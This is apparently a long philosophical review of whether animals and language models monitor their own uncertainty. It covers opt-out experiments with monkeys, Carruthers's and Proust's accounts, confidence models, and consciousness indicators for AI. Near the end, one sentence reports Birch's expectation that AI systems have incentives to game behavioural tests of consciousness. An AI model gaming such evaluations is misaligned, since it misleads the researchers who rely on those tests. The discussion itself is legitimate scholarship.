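Great apes provide better evidence that animals weigh odds and rewards in the way Carruthers's account requires. *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task* gave apes a choice between a small, safe piece of food and a larger one hidden under one of several cups. They chose the safe piece more often when they hadn't seen where the larger one was hidden, when more cups made success less likely, and when the safe piece was larger. The paper attributes the first effect to the apes' sensitivity to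 their own uncertainty. But not seeing the food hidden also lowers the chance of finding it, so a single estimate of risk could explain all three effects.

### Do declining and judging confidence use the same ability?

Carruthers thinks people know their own mental states by applying to themselves the ability they use to work out what others think, which psychologists call mindreading. Macaques show no sign of representing what other macaques know or believe, according to Nicholson and colleagues. If macaques could still represent their own uncertainty, that would be a serious problem for Carruthers's theory.

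Couchman and colleagues think that self-knowledge evolved before mindreading. They ask how an animal could attribute a desire to another without knowing that it had ever wanted anything itself. Carruthers and Williams reply that if self-monitoring were that old, people should be better at it. People's judgements of their own thinking are only weakly accurate and develop late in childhood, while mindreading begins in infancy. Carruthers and Williams accept that an old ability need not improve, but think that evolution should have improved this one because people depend heavily on learning. Neither argument is much evidence about what a macaque does when it declines a trial.

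Experiments on people can test the theory more directly. In 2014, Carruthers predicted that autistic people, who often have difficulty with mindreading, would decline hard trials sensibly but judge their own uncertainty less accurately. Nicholson and colleagues tested this with 21 autistic adults and 22 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ.

In the animal-style task, participants had three seconds to click on the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. A right answer won 10p, a wrong one lost 10p, and clicking a red arrow skipped the trial at no cost. In the other task they always had to answer, then say whether they were confident. "Yes" won 10p if the answer was right and lost 10p if it was wrong, while "no" left their total unchanged. Each task had 60 trials.

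Both groups got about 70% of their answers right and skipped harder trials than the ones they took. But the autistic group's stated confidence was 0.67 standard deviations worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Across all participants, the correlation between skipping the right trials and judging confidence accurately was only 0.12. Scores on two mindreading tests had a correlation of 0.38 with accurate confidence and almost none with skipping the right trials.

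If skipping and judging confidence both depended on representing one's own uncertainty, people who were good at one should tend to be good at the other. But this experiment could easily have missed such a link. The autistic participants skipped about four trials each (6%) and the others about eight (13%), so each person's score was based on very few decisions. With 43 people, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, which includes the correlation of 0.38 that Nicholson and colleagues count as evidence that mindreading and judging confidence rely on a shared ability.

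The payoffs may explain why people skipped so little. Even a guess between two options breaks even on average, so skipping never earned more than answering. Never skipping was therefore the best way to make money, but it gave a participant a score of zero for selective declining. The confidence question had the same payoffs, yet participants said "no" on 20% to 24% of trials. They may have treated it as a question to answer honestly rather than as a bet, which would also weaken the correlation between the tasks.

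Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, ran a stronger test in which participants bet after each answer, as monkeys had in work by Kornell and others. Autistic children and adolescents again did worse than others when they stated their confidence, but not when they bet. Non-autistic adults then did the confidence and betting tasks, each either by itself or alongside a second task that required mindreading. The second task made their stated confidence less accurate but didn't affect their bets. A further experiment used other second tasks to check that the effect wasn't just due to doing two tasks at once.

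These results weaken the assumption that betting sensibly requires the self-knowledge people use to report their confidence. Nicholson and colleagues suggest that people could base their bets on how they feel. When an answer comes easily, it feels good, and people who feel good take more risks.

However, people and monkeys could also share a simpler kind of self-monitoring that doesn't involve mindreading. It could guide their bets and opt-outs, while people use a separate system to report their confidence. Carruthers and Williams concede that their evidence doesn't rule this out (they later wrote about a "model-free" form of metacognition). But they see little reason to believe in two separate systems, and point out that if there were two, the monkeys' ability would no longer be a first step towards human self-awareness. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to connect monkeys'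 self-monitoring to human self-awareness, but it isn't evidence against the simpler system.

### Is the gatekeeper itself metacognitive?

Couchman and colleagues argue that Carruthers's gatekeeper is metacognition under another name. The gatekeeper assesses whether the results of first-order thinking are good enough to produce a correct response, and changes the animal's strategy if they aren't.

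Comstock replies that the gatekeeper only compares strengths, much as the metal strips in a thermostat respond to the temperature without making the thermostat conscious of it. This doesn't answer the objection, because Couchman and colleagues described what the gatekeeper does and did not claim that it was conscious. Carruthers has a better reply. He distinguishes controlling a process from representing it, so the gatekeeper could hold back a plan without having any state that is about the plan.

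But that distinction is harder to apply here than it was to attention. Attention responds to what a perception shows, whereas the gatekeeper responds to the strength of a belief or plan, which is a fact about the animal's mind. A weak belief that the box is dense and a strong one are both about the same box. Whether responding to the difference in strength amounts to representing it depends on what a representation is.

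The later account is less vulnerable to this objection because it includes the poor odds in what the monkey expects to happen if it touches "dense", so no mechanism has to compare the strengths of the monkey's beliefs. But some process still has to turn a noisy impression into an expectation with the right odds, and critics could ask whether that process monitors the impression.

*Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* raises a different problem, arguing that people's feelings of certainty can change when their estimates of probability don't. A lottery might be an example. Someone may not feel certain that their ticket has lost until they read the result in the newspaper, even if the newspaper is more likely to be wrong than the ticket was to win. If so, feeling uncertain must involve more than estimating risk. This counts more against a first-order theory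 of human feelings than against a first-order explanation of monkeys' choices, since a monkey could decline based on the odds alone.

### Asking memory about the world

Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take a memory test after the picture they had to remember had disappeared and before the test appeared. They could see nothing that indicated their risk of failing, so it is less obvious what a first-order estimate of that risk could be based on.

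Carruthers answers that searching one's memory can be a way of asking about the world. The monkey in effect asks what was on the screen, not whether it remembers what was there. If an image of the picture comes to mind, the test looks promising; otherwise, the small, certain reward looks better.

Carruthers and Williams explain curiosity in a similar way. On their view, a curious animal is in a state whose content is a question, such as "where the food is", and this state moves it to search until it acquires a belief that answers the question. The animal doesn't want knowledge as such. A bird that has stored food might try to remember the place, fail, and start looking around. Its ignorance sets off the search, but it doesn't have to think about that ignorance. This would also explain why apes and monkeys look into tubes when they haven't seen where the food went.

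There is some independent evidence for such states. Pigeons and monkeys will accept less food to find out a few seconds early whether any is coming, even though knowing doesn't improve their chances. Ten-month-old infants tend to bang an object on a surface if they have seen it apparently pass through a wall, and to drop it repeatedly if it seemed to float. Carruthers and Williams assume that infants this young aren't metacognitive, so exploring must require something simpler. This makes a first-order explanation of searching plausible, but it doesn't show how a macaque decides to skip a memory test.

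Faint memories are harder for the account to explain than absent ones. Carruthers says the monkey should take the test if its image of the picture is vivid enough. But a faint image and a vivid one can show the same picture, so vividness, like the strength of a belief, is a feature of the monkey's mental state. A monkey that declines because its image is faint is using what Hampton calls a private cue.

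Carruthers and Williams would say that the monkey uses the cue without representing it. In their view, having a memory simply means acting differently than you would without it. This is convincing for the test itself, where the monkey needs the memory to find the right picture, but less convincing for the earlier choice, where the monkey uses the memory to decide whether the test is worth attempting.

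Carruthers and Williams also propose an experiment on people. Participants would search for information while doing a second task. Some would have to judge their own confidence, and others would do something equally hard that didn't involve confidence. If searching depends on metacognition, judging confidence should interfere with it more than the other task does. They predict no difference.

### An AI system that compares expected rewards

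Carruthers's later account is easy to implement in an AI system, and the result amounts to Chow's rule. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and abstaining earns nothing. The system then abstains unless its best answer is at least two-thirds likely to be right. It uses a number where the monkey has anxiety, and it needs no further state representing its own ignorance.

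The gatekeeper would translate into a different rule, under which the system abstains whenever its two best options are too close. When there are only two options, this is equivalent to setting a minimum probability for the best one. With more options, the rules can disagree:

| Question | Probabilities of the four options | Comparing expected rewards | Requiring a 10-point lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
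| A | 50%, 46%, 2%, 2% | Abstain | Abstain |
| B | 50%, 17%, 17%, 16% | Abstain | Answer |

The best answer is equally likely to be right on both questions, so its expected reward is the same (−0.5 points), and only the gatekeeper's rule treats them differently.

Experimenters could use this difference to compare Carruthers's two explanations in animals. In a six-choice test, they could make two options hard to tell apart on some trials, and on the rest make one option stand out slightly from the other five. They would adjust the trials so that animals were equally accurate on both kinds when they had to answer. An animal that compares expected outcomes should decline both kinds about equally often, while an animal with a gatekeeper should decline the first kind more.

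Changing the penalty is a simpler way to test whether a language model compares expected rewards. The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly responded to such changes, so they fit Carruthers's account poorly, at least in that test. GPT-4o did abstain more when Kumaran and colleagues told it to answer only at a higher level of confidence. The instruction mentioned the model's own confidence, but GPT-4o could have followed it by checking only how probable its best option was.

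## Can a confidence signal be about one's own mind without concepts of mind?

An AI system can decline a question by checking only how probable its best answer is, while a person might decline by thinking "I don't know this". Some philosophers and psychologists place monkeys between the two, because they think an animal can monitor its own thinking without a concept of thinking, knowledge or doubt. They disagree about whether such an animal also represents its own mind.

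### Feelings about a task

The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls this ability procedural metacognition. When someone tries to recall a name, the search varies in how quickly it starts and how many rival names it brings up. The brain has learned from past attempts how these features tend to relate to success. It turns them into a feeling, such as ease or doubt, which the person uses to decide whether to keep trying.

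In a blog post, *How does metacognition work?*, Proust argues that the brain can do this without inspecting what the memory is about. (Similarly, someone on a crackling phone line can tell that the other person will probably mishear them, whatever they are discussing.)

Much of Proust's evidence comes from children too young to report their uncertainty reliably. In a 2013 experiment by Paulus and others, children aged about three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, then had to pick each animal's partner from four options. They reported no more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but they looked longer at the smileys that stood for high confidence after answering correctly. A signal of accuracy can affect where a child looks without affecting what the child reports, though this result doesn't show what the signal is about.

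In 2016, Goupil and Kouider tested infants aged 12 and 18 months. An infant saw a toy go into one of two boxes, pointed to a box after a delay, and then searched in it for the toy, which was out of reach. Search time depended on both the delay and whether the infant had chosen correctly. Proust argues that memory strength can't explain this, because search time would then depend only on the delay. But memory strength also varies between trials with the same delay. An infant with a strong memory of the toy in the left box would be more likely to point there and would also search longer, simply because the infant was surer where the toy was.

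Proust also cites a 2014 experiment in which monkeys collected tokens for right answers and lost them all for a wrong one. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, but then they had to wait. They cashed in mostly when they were uncertain. Proust concludes that they combined the reward with their own uncertainty, but an estimate of risk would give the same result. A monkey with six tokens stands to lose 0.6 of a token on average if it is 90% likely to be right, and 2.4 tokens if it is 60% likely to be right. If the wait is as bad as losing one token, it should cash in only on the harder trial.

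A better test of Proust's account would change how easily a monkey processes a picture without changing the picture, the monkey's accuracy or the payoffs. Experimenters could flash the same picture beforehand, too briefly for the monkey to notice. If the monkey then declined less often, its opt-outs would depend on its own processing. If its opt-outs still depended only on the odds of a reward, that would count against Proust's account. Ferrigno and others came close to this test when they found a confidence illusion in monkeys, but they changed how clearly the monkeys could see the pictures, which is a public cue.

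### Is swatting a fly metacognitive?

The brain constantly predicts the results of movements and corrects them. Carruthers objects that if this kind of monitoring and control counts as metacognition, the motor system is metacognitive and the term becomes trivial.

Proust replies that metacognition has to serve a goal of getting or using information, and that it produces conscious feelings the animal can act on or ignore. Squinting is a way of trying to see better, so it can express metacognition. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light also controls what reaches the eye, but its function is to protect the eye.

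This reply keeps most of the motor system out, but it doesn't explain why the remaining feelings are about the mind. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan points out that Proust denies these feelings are metarepresentations, so something else has to make them metacognitive. Langland-Hassan also takes up a challenge from the psychologist Josef Perner. A monkey may opt out because it judges the trial to be difficult, but that judgement need not be about the monkey. "This room is hot" isn't about the speaker either, although both judgements depend on who is judging.

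Langland-Hassan's own solution accepts that the animal's judgement is about the task. People can turn such a judgement into self-knowledge by following the rule that if a question is very difficult, they should believe they don't know the answer. Monkeys would then have only one component of human self-knowledge. If this is right, making easy questions feel hard should affect both when people opt out and what they say they know. It would count against this view if someone could no longer sense difficulty but still reported their own ignorance accurately.

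### Regulating oneself and informing others

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, do require a representation of reliability, but their standard for one is easy to meet. Suppose a group of neurons represents the length of a line by its average firing rate. The disagreement among the neurons carries information about how reliable this estimate is. If the brain uses the disagreement to decide how much weight to give the estimate, Shea and colleagues count it as a representation of reliability, and therefore as metacognition, but they don't count information that the brain never uses.

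In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea calls procedural metacognition more than first-order because it concerns the process it regulates. For example, a student might be trained to accept each step of a mathematical proof without any sense that one line follows from another. On this view, the student lacks a feeling about the reasoning, and someone could have or lack that feeling even without concepts such as "valid" or "belief".

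Boxes of dots could provide a test of whether a monkey's confidence signal meets Shea and colleagues' definition. Suppose two boxes both look like level 34 to a monkey, and the boundary between sparse and dense is 30.5. If the monkey's impressions have a standard deviation of 3 levels for the first box and 6 for the second, the first has about an 88% chance of being dense and the second about 72%. A monkey that declined the second box more often would meet the definition, because it would be using the reliability of its impression as well as the impression itself, whereas one whose opt-outs depended only on how dense the box looked would not. Carruthers could still answer that the 72% is about the box rather than about the monkey's own mind.

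Shea and colleagues think this implicit system is common among animals, and that only people have a second, explicit one. A single brain can learn which of its sources of information to trust through ordinary learning. But when two people hunt a rabbit together, neither has direct access to the reliability signals in the other's brain, so they have to tell each other how good a view they have. The explicit system makes these signals available for speech. In line with this, pairs of people make better joint judgements about what they see when they tell each other how sure they are.

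Shea and colleagues suggest looking for an explicit system in animals by training an animal to bet and then reversing the rewards, so that a high bet is rewarded after a wrong answer but not after a right one. An animal whose confidence automatically triggers a high bet should find this very hard. Experimenters would need to reward right answers separately, or the animal could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Slow success would prove little, because the animal could relearn the link by trial and error, as it could if a red and a green light swapped meanings. It would be more impressive if an animal learned to reverse its bets in one task and then did so immediately in another.

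### What Carruthers and Williams now accept

Carruthers explained animal curiosity as a state whose content is a question about the world. Proust asked how the animal detects the gap in its information, and suggested that a full answer might just describe procedural metacognition in other terms.

In 2022, Carruthers and Williams accepted part of this. They distinguished model-based metacognition, which requires at least a simple model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents one of the animal's own mental states or processes without such a model. They now think that curiosity, interest and failed memory searches involve a signal with the content "unknown". They also accept that animals track how heavily they are using their working memory and other executive resources, and weigh this when deciding how much mental effort to exert.

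*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* explains how the "unknown" signal might work. A chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the top male. One group of neurons represents the top male winning, and another represents the challenger winning. Each inhibits the other, so neither becomes active enough to settle the question of who wins. Carruthers first suggested that this failure could cause curiosity by itself, without anything in the chimpanzee having to represent its ignorance.

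He later proposed a third group of neurons that signals ignorance and competes with the other two. This explains why curiosity often starts almost immediately. If it depended on a failure to reach a decision, it would have to wait for a time limit to pass. Models with a similar extra signal have also explained how people quickly decide that a string of letters isn't a word.

Carruthers and Williams still exclude opt-outs. Human confidence judgements and the tests used with animals seem to draw on different mental resources, so passing the tests isn't evidence of even a simple model of the mind. Opt-outs also don't need a model-free signal if an estimate of risk is enough to explain them, as Carruthers and Williams argued in 2019.

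That exclusion is easier to defend for perception than for memory. If a failed memory search produces a signal meaning "unknown", a monkey that declined Hampton's memory test because of that signal would be using model-free metacognition. Carruthers and Williams could say that the monkey responds only to the absence of an image, but then the same explanation should apply to failed memory searches in general.

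Recording from neurons and silencing them could test whether the proposed ignorance signal exists. If it does, some neurons should become active soon after an animal fails to recognise something, whatever the thing is, and silencing them should reduce exploration without making recognition worse. If curiosity began only after a fixed delay, Carruthers's earlier explanation would be more plausible.

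Behaviour alone is less informative. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes octopuses that explored plastic toys equally often whether or not they were hungry, so they probably weren't mistaking the toys for food. But Nagel explains curiosity as an appetite for surprise, which would predict the same behaviour.

The claim about mental effort is simpler to test. Experimenters could offer an animal two tasks that have the same reward, duration and error rate but differ in how much working memory they take. If the animal consistently avoided the task that takes more, that would suggest it tracks its own effort. If it showed no preference, that would count against the claim.

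### Noticing an error

People often know that they have pressed the wrong button as soon as they press it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three mathematical models of confidence, two of which allow for this. They use "first-order" and "second-order" to describe how a system computes its confidence, which is a separate question from whether the confidence is about the world or the mind.

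Suppose someone judges whether dots are drifting left or right, and is right 84% of the time. On one trial, the evidence gives a 65% chance of rightward motion, so the person answers "right". The models could then give these results:

| Model | What confidence uses | Confidence in "right" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order | The evidence behind the choice | 65% |
| Post-decisional | The same evidence, plus later evidence that alone gives an 86% chance of left | 23% |
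| Second-order | A separate sample of evidence that alone gives an 86% chance of left, plus the fact that the person chose "right" | 39% |

In the first-order model, confidence in a two-way choice can't fall below 50%, because if it did, the person would have chosen the other answer. The person can therefore be unsure but can't conclude that they have probably made an error, as they can in the other two models. All three models can produce the folded X, so finding it in an animal doesn't help us choose between them.

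In the second-order model, the person judges their own answer much as they would judge someone else's. The 39% figure holds if the two samples are equally reliable and their noise has a correlation of 0.5. If the second sample favoured neither direction, confidence would be 72% rather than 50%, because the person's own choice is evidence about which way the dots were moving. Only this model predicts that making a choice itself changes confidence.

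Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment with anagrams. People's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they rated it after deciding than when they rated it before. But people who rate their confidence later may have had more time to think, which would fit the post-decisional model. *Metacognition in human decision-making* also concludes that confidence and error detection rely on further processing after the choice, within the systems that made it.

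Scott and others (2014) reported that people whose choices are no better than chance can still have confidence that tracks which choices are right. They call this "blind insight". The first-order model can't easily explain it, but a separate source of evidence could.

Noticing an error doesn't require a representation of one's own mind. A monkey could register that the box was sparse after all and that it touched "dense", which are facts about a box and a movement. The full second-order calculation goes further, because it estimates the hidden evidence behind the choice. But an animal could learn from experience which combinations of later evidence and choice usually lead to food, without making that estimate. It would be stronger evidence of such a representation if a monkey that had to answer in a hurry gave its own answers less weight before it had learned how often hurried answers fail.

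O'Neill, Lagnado and Fleming (2025) describe a more demanding kind of self-assessment in *Metacognition as modal cognition*. Suppose someone who detects a faint light 84% of the time reports seeing nothing. They can ask whether they would have seen the light this time if it had been on. In one of the paper's examples, the noise was so unfavourable that the answer is almost certainly no. Working this out requires a model of one's own perception, so answering such questions correctly would be evidence of model-based metacognition.

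### Is a language model's stated confidence second-order?

Kumaran and colleagues suggested that language models make a separate evaluation of their answers. Verbal confidence would be a second-order signal in Fleming and Daw's sense if that evaluation drew on partly separate evidence.

The difference between verbal confidence and token-probability confidence does not show that they have separate sources, because a noisy reading of the same evidence would also differ. A separate source should also add information about which answers are right. In the newer models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran found that the part of verbal confidence unrelated to token probabilities predicted abstention but not correctness. This counts against a useful second source in those models, but models that reason at length may or may not have one. Shea and colleagues would expect a report based on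 direct access to an internal signal to track accuracy fairly closely. Verbal confidence tracks accuracy only weakly, which also suggests that models infer it from indirect cues.

Error detection would be a stronger test. With four options, the most probable one always has at least a 25% chance, so a simple first-order system should never rate its top choice below that. Experimenters could look for lower ratings and check whether they fall mainly on wrong answers. They would have to use the model's most probable answer each time. If the software picks answers partly at random, the model will sometimes give an answer to which it assigned a lower probability than another option, and it could then "detect" the error by using the same probabilities again. Even a genuine success might be post-decisional, since a second prompt lets the model process the question again.

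Experimenters could separate these possibilities by showing a model an answer and saying either that the model gave it earlier or that an equally accurate, independent system did. On the second-order account, the other system's answer should usually raise confidence more, because the model's own answer shares more errors with the evidence the model uses to check it. In the example with dots, when that evidence favours neither side, an independent observer's choice would raise confidence to 84%, compared with 72% for one's own. If a language model instead became more confident simply because the answer was its own, its stated confidence would reflect commitment to the answer more than a new check of whether it was right.

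## Is declining under uncertainty evidence of consciousness?

A monkey's brain could produce a signal of doubt, and use it to opt out, without the monkey feeling unsure. Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to be in that state, as it does to be in pain. Higher-order theories tie this kind of consciousness to a system's representation of its own states, so opt-outs might be evidence of it. But the theories disagree about what kind of representation is necessary.

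### What higher-order theories require

The philosopher William Lycan argues for higher-order theories of consciousness as follows. If a mental state is conscious, its owner is aware of being in it. Being aware of something involves representing it, so the owner of a conscious state must also have a representation of that state. Critics can reject the first premise, since an animal might feel pain without being aware that it is in pain.

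For David Rosenthal, the second representation is a thought that one is in the state, and it has a structure like that of a sentence. Someone consciously sees a red apple if they also think, in effect, that they are seeing something red. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, asked for slightly less. On that account, the perception only has to be available to a faculty that could form such thoughts. (Carruthers has since come to favour a different theory.)

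Neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory doesn't require thoughts of this kind. Activity in the brain's visual areas can come from a real object, imagination or random noise. On this theory, a perception is conscious when a monitoring mechanism labels it reliable and the label feeds into the system's general beliefs and decisions.

The three readings of a declined trial therefore count differently under the two main versions:

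| Reading of the opt-out | Evidence of a thought about one's own state? | Evidence of a monitor for perception? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned avoidance | No | No |
| First-order estimate of risk | No | Possibly, if the estimate allows for how noisy the perception is |
| Metarepresentation | Yes, but only if it is a thought and not a simpler signal | Yes, but only if it concerns the perception and not just the answer |

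The last condition is hard to meet in the usual experiments. A monkey looking at a box near level 30 probably sees the dots clearly and is unsure only whether to call them sparse or dense. A reality monitor would label that perception as reliable even though the monkey declines. On Rosenthal's version, the thought "I am unsure whether this box is dense" would make the monkey's uncertainty conscious, but not its perception of the dots. Having that thought would still show that the monkey can have higher-order thoughts, which would make it more likely that some of its other states are conscious.

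A "no" in the table means only that the opt-out provides no evidence of consciousness. On the first-order theories of Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, a perception is conscious if its fine-grained content is available for forming beliefs and making decisions. A monkey that estimates its risk from the dots would be conscious of them, but so might a monkey that never declines. In *Getting It Together*, Comstock and Bauer (2018) accept a first-order explanation of opt-outs but still think the monkeys more than likely have phenomenal consciousness. They think metacognition may well be sufficient for consciousness but isn't obviously necessary.

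Some philosophers argue that because people are conscious of their uncertainty when they opt out, monkeys that behave the same way probably are too. Carruthers objects that the behavior may not depend on the experience being conscious. A shopper who picks a ripe tomato usually has a conscious experience of red, but she picks it because she sees that it is red and believes that red tomatoes are ripe. She would make the same choice if the perception weren't conscious. Similarly, a person or monkey who is uncertain could opt out even if the uncertainty weren't conscious.

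### A memory test for consciousness

Shea and Heyes (2009), in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, propose a test that doesn't assume a higher-order theory. The test is to find something that people seem to do only when conscious of the relevant facts, work out the mechanism, and look for the same mechanism in animals. One example is learning to blink at a tone that signals a puff of air to the eye. When the puff comes shortly after the tone ends, people seem to learn only if they notice the connection, though they can learn without noticing it if the tone is still playing when the puff comes.

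They apply this method to Hampton's 2001 memory experiment. They think the monkey probably had an internal signal that represented its own memory, because it would be a mistake to take the test without a memory or to decline it with a good one. But a computer can also keep track of its own memory registers, and it is very unlikely to be conscious. So the monkey's signal by itself is not good evidence of consciousness.

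Shea and Heyes look for what is missing by considering how people consciously remember a picture. People can tell that a memory is weak whatever weakened it, and they can use this knowledge for almost any purpose. An animal's signal should be just as flexible. Their proposals for testing this amount to four steps:

1. Train a monkey on memory tests that it can decline, with waits of different lengths.
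2. On occasional trials, keep the wait short and vary how long the picture stays on the screen. Reward the monkey on these trials whatever it answers, so that it can't learn from them that brief pictures lead to errors.
3. Weaken the memory directly, with drugs or electrical stimulation, and compare the results with a sham treatment. The monkey may know from everyday life that brief glimpses are hard to remember, but it has no such experience of the experimenters' treatment.
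4. Change the required actions. The monkey might have to pull levers instead of touching symbols, or choose a picture it hasn't seen before.

A monkey that still declined mainly when its memory was weak would have the right kind of signal. The third step needs one more control, because a drug might also make the monkey drowsy, and the monkey could learn to decline when drowsy. A second drug that causes drowsiness but does not impair memory would help rule this out.

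Macaques have already passed part of this test. After learning to opt out and bet in perception tasks, they did the same in memory tasks. This is some evidence that their uncertainty signal doesn't depend on one cause of difficulty. It is weaker evidence that the signal can guide many kinds of action, since the monkeys could keep using the responses they had already learned.

The link to consciousness also needs testing. Shea and Heyes arrived at their requirement by introspection, and they accept that experimenters would have to check whether people meet it only when they report a conscious memory. They also suggest that flexible use might be good evidence of consciousness even without metarepresentation. This would bring their view close to global workspace theory, which holds that information is conscious when it is broadcast to many brain systems. Declining a test would then be only one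 of many flexible uses of a memory, and the others might be just as informative.

### Does metacognition have to be conscious?

Comstock thinks metacognition is conscious by definition. People can't think about their own thoughts without being conscious of what they are doing, and this always involves some feeling, such as the frustration of having a name on the tip of one's tongue. They don't think about their thoughts while asleep or under general anaesthesia. Comstock suspects that what others call "implicit metacognition" is just cognition.

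This definition makes it harder to show that an animal is metacognitive. An opt-out is evidence of consciousness only if it comes from metacognition in this sense, and Comstock thinks no experiment has yet established that. The proposed solution is to build a profile of conscious metacognition in people and then look for it in animals. The profile would combine carefully trained self-reports with bodily responses, brain activity, cell types, genes and a measure of how much information the brain integrates. A close match in a monkey would be strong evidence of conscious metacognition, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because the same capacity might depend on different cells or genes in monkeys.

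*Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) takes the opposite view. It defines metacognition as self-knowledge that several parts of a system share, and consciousness as self-knowledge that only the whole system has. The paper argues that the anaesthetic propofol removes consciousness before it removes all metacognitive function, citing evidence that propofol reduces information held only by the whole system more than it reduces information shared among the parts. This suggests that the two kinds of information can vary separately, but it doesn't show that anaesthetised people can still judge their own answers unless one already accepts the paper's definition of metacognition.

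The young children whose gaze reflected their accuracy, but whose reports did not, may be a more direct example of confidence without awareness. Or they may have felt surer when they were right but been unable to say so.

Blindsight is clearer evidence that correct behaviour can occur without awareness. People with damage to the primary visual cortex can sometimes respond correctly to things they say they can't see. In 1995, Cowey and Stoerig reported experiments on monkeys with such damage on one side of the brain. At suitable brightness levels, the monkeys touched the location of a target in their "blind" half of the visual field with almost 100% accuracy. In a second task, the monkeys learned to touch a box when there was no target, as was the case in half of the training trials. When the experimenters occasionally put a target in the blind half, the monkeys touched the "no target" box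 92–98% of the time.

Shea and Heyes point out that this result shows blindsight in monkeys only if healthy monkeys see consciously, which is the point in dispute. The monkeys might also have had a faint impression of the target that was more like a blank screen than like the targets they had trained on. Either response earned food on those trials, so the monkeys lost no food by reporting a faint target as a blank.

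Blindsight is evidence that answers can be accurate without awareness, but accurate confidence without awareness is a separate claim. Experimenters could test it by dimming the targets until the monkeys made errors, then having them bet on each location they touched. If the monkeys bet more on right answers than on wrong ones in the blind half of their visual field, while still reporting no target there, their confidence would seem to be accurate without visual awareness. If they did this only in the healthy half, even when accuracy was the same in both halves, that would support a link between confidence and awareness.

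In their 2010 conclusion about monitoring, Smith and colleagues left open whether monkeys are fully self-aware. In a 2005 passage that Comstock quotes, Smith and Washburn link human metacognition to consciousness because people can easily introspect their uncertainty and express it. Monkeys can't report their uncertainty in this way, so opt-out curves similar to those of humans don't establish the same link for them. Hampton was more cautious and said that the experience of remembering can't be studied in animals.

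### Monitoring as an indicator in AI

AI systems can report doubt, but the reports may not reflect anything they experience. In 2023, Butlin, Long and others therefore proposed judging whether AI systems are conscious by how they work. Their working hypothesis was that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. They drew 14 indicators from several theories of consciousness. A system with more of these indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, though none is supposed to prove it.

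Four of the indicators come from higher-order theories. One is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. Another requires a system that forms beliefs, chooses actions and tends strongly to believe what the monitor marks as reliable. The other two concern how the system produces and encodes its perceptions.

Butlin, Long and others also sketch how engineers could build the monitor. A second network would read the activity in one layer of the first and output the probability that the layer represents the world accurately. A language model's uncertainty head is very similar, but it assesses an answer rather than a perception, and its output is often used only to determine whether the system withholds that answer. The head would only partly satisfy the monitoring indicator, and would do little to satisfy the indicator that requires general beliefs and decisions.

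How much an indicator counts depends on how confident one is in the theory behind it. Someone might think it 60% likely that the right computations are enough for consciousness and, if they are, 20% likely that reality monitoring theory is true. They should then give a system that fully met the theory's conditions a 12% chance of being conscious, plus whatever other theories add. An uncertainty head would add much less.

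Later work keeps the general approach. A 2025 paper on indicators also considers only computational theories, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, which compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) looks for features that several theories share, including metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive regulation. Abstaining on the right questions could be a sign of regulation, but a fixed threshold can produce the same behaviour.

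### Engineered and imitated doubt

Evidence for consciousness is strong only if it would be much less likely without consciousness. Suppose someone gives an animal a 10% chance of being conscious, then learns that it flexibly declines hard trials. If they think this behaviour is three times as likely in a conscious animal as in an unconscious one, the chance rises to 25%. Now suppose they also give a 10% chance to a language model whose developers rewarded it for abstaining. The training would probably produce abstention whether or not the model was conscious. If abstention is only 1.1 times as likely in a conscious model, the chance rises only to about 11%.

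Imitation makes the problem worse because language models learn from text in which people often say that they are unsure, so a model can produce convincing expressions of doubt by continuing a familiar pattern. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that designing a system to mimic the outward signs of consciousness undermines those signs as evidence that it is conscious. In their view, aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways without having copied us would be better candidates for consciousness. According to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch expects AI systems to have incentives to game behavioural tests and recommends looking for deeper indicators.

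Laboratory monkeys are also trained to opt out, so part of this objection applies to them. However, they haven't learned from descriptions of human doubt, and they are closely related to humans, which is a separate reason to think they may be conscious.

Imitation and engineering also weaken the evidence in different ways. A model can imitate doubt without any mechanism for monitoring itself. If engineers build a real monitor, the mechanism exists whatever their reasons for building it, and under reality monitoring theory it would count as much as an evolved one if it met all the theory's conditions.

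### Looking inside the machine

Researchers can therefore reply to the imitation objection by studying what produces a model's abstentions. *the state of ai consciousness research* describes how they can read, steer or remove a model's internal features, including ones that never appear in its output. They can examine and alter these features far more completely than they can a monkey's neurons. Studying a model's internals may also be necessary, since a system's design, training and behaviour don't always reveal whether it has an indicator of consciousness, as Butlin, Long and others note.

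A feature that looks like uncertainty might represent doubt only as a topic, because the training data contains so much writing about it. Researchers could check whether the feature is active when the text describes a character who is unsure of something the model can answer correctly, and whether it is active when the model is likely to be wrong but the text doesn't mention doubt. A feature that tracked the model's errors rather than the topic would be harder to explain as imitation. To meet the indicators from reality monitoring theory, it would also have to assess the model's perceptions and affect its beliefs and actions more generally.

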